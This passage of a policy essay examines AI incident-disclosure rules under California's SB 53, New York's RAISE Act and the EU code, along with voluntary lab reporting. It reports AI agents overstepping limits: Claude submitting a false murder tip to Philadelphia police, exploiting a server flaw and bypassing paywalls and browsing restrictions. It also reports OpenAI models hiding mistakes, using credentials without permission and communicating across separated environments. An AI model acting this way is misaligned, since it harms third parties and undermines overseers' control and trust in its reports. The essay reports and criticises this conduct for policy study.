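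Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the administration's AI policy. President Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating it might have information about one of the murders.

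CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and no detective had received it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and told technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

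Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such behaviour into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic attributed most of this to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. It said that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and begun changing its training. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, adds that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal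 evaluations.

The report does not name the affected organisations. Anthropic said that some had asked it not to and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a sound reason to hide a software flaw, but it hardly applies to a public tip form, and in this case the police spoke publicly themselves.

None of the three laws appears to have set a deadline for telling the police or the public.

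| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred |
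| EU code of practice | Serious harm involving the largest models | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

A tip that ended up in a spam folder does not come close to meeting these definitions. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models, so Haiku 4.5 may well fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, in which case SB 53 would not cover it whatever it did. Excluding minor incidents is reasonable up to a point, because officials would soon stop reading the reports if developers had to report every odd form an agent submitted. But a false tip that got through the spam filter could have sent detectives after an innocent person, who would need to hear about the mistake quickly even if nobody else did.

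Shorter deadlines would not have helped much either, because they run from when the company discovers an incident. A developer that checked its records only once a year could take up to 380 days to report an incident and still meet California's 15-day limit. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. The earliest incident dated to April, and the company began the review that found them on 23 July. Requiring developers to search their agents' records every week would probably speed up reporting more than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

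### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September 2026, three weeks before the police learned of the tip, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. Misalignment is OpenAI's term for cases in which a model departs from what its developer intended. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026), models had hidden mistakes, used login details without permission, put material on the public internet and found ways to communicate between training environments that should have been separate.

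OpenAI called its earlier disclosures too ad hoc and now aims to publish sooner, even before it has finished investigating. This improves on the laws, which would not have required most of these six reports. It also helps rivals, whose models may behave in the same way. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a new process for staff to report problems inside the company, where most of this evidence starts.

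But OpenAI decides which incidents to report, and no official can punish it for leaving one out. If it finds 30 incidents and publishes six, readers cannot tell whether it chose the six worst or the six least embarrassing. It could remove much of this doubt by publishing the total and its reasons for omitting cases, and by letting an outside evaluator read the unpublished ones.

### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

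When a company hides an incident, the public may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Employees can sue if the company retaliates.

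These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on the payments team who discovered that an agent was copying customers' emails would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections, but the state has a similar general law. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

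Outside researchers have less protection in the United States. A developer can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use, even someone looking for dangerous flaws, and might threaten to sue. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this does not prevent private lawsuits. In 2024, more than 300 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models responsibly.

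The EU's code does more. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their largest models, and not to take legal action against those who respect users' data and the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. The code does little for people whom no company has selected, though they find many of the flaws in agents. One such person, a Cursor user, spotted Kimi's name in the product's network traffic.

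### Does mandatory disclosure do enough good?

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress under which licensed outside organisations would check whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. Insurers could then use the results to set prices. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach.

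Their main point is right, and the Philadelphia tip supports it, because the police could not have recognised the tip as Claude's work. Their comparison with aviation is weaker. They point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, but American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, which investigators criticised after two 737 MAX crashes. An outside checker needs enough independence and staff to disagree with the company.

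The $500 million threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spares most small developers, for whom cost is a serious concern. The largest developers already write safety frameworks and system cards, so the extra work is modest. Complying with several sets of rules costs them more. A developer could have to report the same incident within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and two days under the EU's code, each with its own definitions. New York reduced this burden by copying much of California's law, and its oversight office can accept federal rules for incident reporting in place of its own, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

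Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what the public sees, but a much weaker reason to withhold information from officials who must protect the public. A regulator can learn how much compute was used to train a model without telling the developer's rivals. California keeps more from the public than it needs to. According to a summary of the bill on CalMatters, incident reports and risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they cannot request developers' reports.

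A stronger objection is that disclosure produces paperwork nobody checks. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, but the law doesn't give it power to inspect a developer's systems. SB 53's penalties are also small. A $1 million fine would be about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though a developer could face several fines. An EU fine could be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

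The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It says the plan lists duties that actually form a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, comparable reports and outside audits cannot work until other measures are in place. An official cannot compare two developers' reports if each developer used a different test.

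Experience with restaurant hygiene grades suggests that disclosure works best when someone other than the company produces the grade. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade from its hygiene inspectors. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Later researchers disputed the fall in illness, arguing that an unusual outbreak before the policy had distorted the comparison. Even the improvement Jin and Leslie found depended on inspectors visiting kitchens and on a grade that customers could read at the door. Under SB 53, developers write their own standards and report on how well they have met them.

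From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymise and combine the information, so a company choosing an agent may learn how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.
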